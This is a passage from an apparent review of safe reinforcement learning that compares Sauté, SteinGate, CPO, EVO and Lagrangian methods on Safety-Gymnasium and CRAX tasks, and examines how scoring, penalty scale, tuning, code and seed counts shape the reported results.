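An average doesn't show how often a method breaks an almost-sure constraint, so Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, counted the runs that broke it. They propose a competing method, also called SteinGate, which compares the distribution of recent run costs with one the designer considers acceptable. If the two are close enough, the next update raises reward. Otherwise, it lowers cost.

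They tested it on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25 and trained each method for 10 million steps with six seeds. The baselines were CPO, Sauté, Simmer and EVO, which models the least safe runs with statistics designed for rare events. They used the OmniSafe code for Sauté and the other standard baselines. The table gives the percentage of runs within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those runs.

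| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointCircle1 | CarCircle1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8%, 19.2 | 25.7%, 22.9 | 77.5%, 47.2 | 57.8%, 18.2 |
| EVO | 98.8%, 3.7 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 99.0%, 44.3 | 99.5%, 15.6 |
| Sauté | 56.3%, 14.3 | 57.5%, 17.5 | 99.2%, 41.3 | 99.8%, 14.3 |
| Simmer | 85.8%, 12.3 | 69.8%, 15.6 | 91.5%, 40.8 | 97.7%, 14.5 |
| SteinGate | 98.7%, 9.8 | 99.8%, 12.7 | 99.2%, 46.2 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

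Sauté did well on the circle tasks, where the robot earns reward by circling and incurs cost when it leaves a permitted area. On the two goal tasks, it went over the limit in 44% and 43% of runs, a clear failure for a method that aims to keep every run within budget. The table doesn't show how far over the limit those runs went.

Sauté's results are still better than those of CPO, which constrains only the average cost. On the goal tasks, CPO kept about a quarter of its runs within the limit, less than half of Sauté's share. This comparison does not include Lagrangian methods.

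Chemingui and colleagues write that SteinGate consistently earned more reward than Sauté and Simmer in runs that stayed within the limit. Their figures show this only for the circle tasks. On PointGoal1, Sauté's runs within the limit earned 14.3 on average, compared with 9.8 for SteinGate's.

However, this measure favors methods that often exceed the limit, because it leaves out the runs that did so. If those runs count as zero reward, Sauté's average on PointGoal1 falls to 8.0, against 9.6 for SteinGate and 10.6 for Simmer. On CarGoal1, Sauté averages 10.1, SteinGate 12.6 and Simmer 10.9. Sauté still beats CPO, which averages 5.0 and 5.9 on the two tasks, and EVO, which is very safe but earns little reward.

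### Average costs and individual runs

The results disagree partly because they were scored differently. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian passed Point Goal with an average cost of 24.9, but most runs could still have exceeded the limit. Sootla and colleagues showed individual runs and tail costs, which made Lagrangian methods look much worse.

Scoring on average cost can hide Sauté's advantage over a Lagrangian method, but it doesn't explain why Sauté did badly in CRAX. A policy that keeps every run within the limit of 25 also has an average of at most 25. Sauté's averages of 94 and 481 mean that many runs exceeded 25 units of undiscounted cost.

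### Random hazards

Besides fixing the hazard's position, Sootla and colleagues ended each driving episode once the robot reached its goal. In PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, the robot receives a new goal at a random place each time it reaches one, so it has to pass among the hazards repeatedly. Ji and colleagues found that the cost of safe learning algorithms oscillated more on highly random robot navigation tasks than on tasks where a robot only has to keep below a speed limit.

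The results of Chemingui and colleagues fit this explanation, since Sauté met the limit in over 99% of runs on the circle tasks and in under 60% on the goal tasks. Despite the randomness of the goal tasks, a safe enough policy was available to Sauté, but it did not find one. SteinGate and EVO kept nearly 99% or more of their runs within the limit on these tasks, as did the agent of Moghimi and Ávila Pires on CarGoal1.

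Random hazards explain less of Sauté's high cost in CRAX. Point Circle at level 1 has only a boundary and no hazards, and Sauté's average cost there was 46, slightly more than plain PPO's. Humanoid Velocity has only a speed limit, and Sauté's average cost was 481. On the similar circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, Sauté met the limit almost every time. The two versions of the circle task are not identical, but the contrast suggests that the settings or the code are the more likely cause.

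### Reward scale and penalty size

Tomilin and colleagues used a penalty of −1 on all eight tasks, although the tasks' rewards differ greatly. Dividing plain PPO's total reward at level 1 by the number of steps in a full episode gives about 0.04 per step on Point Goal and 2.7 on Humanoid Velocity. The penalty is therefore about 27 times the average reward per step on the first task and less than half of it on the second. The agent still has a reason to stay within its budget on Humanoid Velocity, because the penalty replaces the reward, so overspending loses it more than 3.7 per step. But a suitable penalty depends on the scale of the reward, as noted earlier, so one value is unlikely to suit both tasks.

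A Lagrangian method can correct a poor starting value for its multiplier, because the multiplier rises until the average cost comes down. Sauté's penalty is fixed, so the algorithm can't correct it if it is too small or too large. This may be why Sauté was the most sensitive method when Tomilin and colleagues varied the methods' settings, while the safety of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID method and FOCOPS changed little.

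### Tuning and implementation

The studies differed in how much tuning they did and which methods they tuned. Tomilin and colleagues used one default configuration for the main comparison. In separate experiments they varied general learning settings, such as the size of policy updates, for PPO-Lagrangian, the PID method, P3O and FOCOPS, but not for Sauté. Lowering PPO's clipping parameter from 0.3 to 0.1, which restricts each policy update more tightly, raised the reward on Point Push from between 25 and 34 to above 81 for PPO-Lagrangian, the PID method and P3O. Sauté also builds on PPO, so it might have gained as much. Chemingui and colleagues gave all methods the same networks and core settings, which is fair in one sense but may suit some methods better than others.

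Different code for the same algorithm can also produce very different results. Ji and colleagues compared their implementations with older ones on a task where a simulated humanoid must stay below a speed limit. They report reward as a fraction of plain PPO's reward, and cost as a multiple of the allowed cost.

| Lagrangian TRPO, humanoid with speed limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues' own code | 0.72 | 2.38 |
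| Safety Starter Agents | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.71 | 0.79 |

One version of the algorithm exceeds the limit, another earns almost no reward, and the third does well on both. Sootla and colleagues built their baselines on Safety Starter Agents, whose version of CPO had an average cost of 1.99 times the limit on PointGoal1 in the same tests. The version by Ji and colleagues had an average cost of 1.10 times the limit. A comparison between Sauté and "CPO" or "the Lagrangian method" therefore depends heavily on which implementation the researchers used.

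PPO-Lagrangian's near-perfect record in CRAX doesn't hold on every benchmark either. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded its average limit on 7 of 26 tasks in the tests by Ji and colleagues, which do not include Sauté.

Tomilin and colleagues checked their version of PPO-Lagrangian against OmniSafe's on a task in which a four-legged robot must stay below a speed limit. Both reached a reward of about 3,000 with a cost close to 25. The team reports no such check for Sauté. Running CRAX's Sauté code and OmniSafe's on the same task, with a safety discount of 1, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the code.

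With few seeds, small differences between methods may be due to chance. Tomilin and colleagues trained their methods with 20 seeds and measured how uncertain the average result would be with fewer. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Sootla and colleagues used five seeds, on different tasks, so the 6% difference in reward between Sauté and Lagrangian TRPO on Point Goal could easily be chance. The difference in average cost, 0.19 against 19.2, is far too large to be chance.
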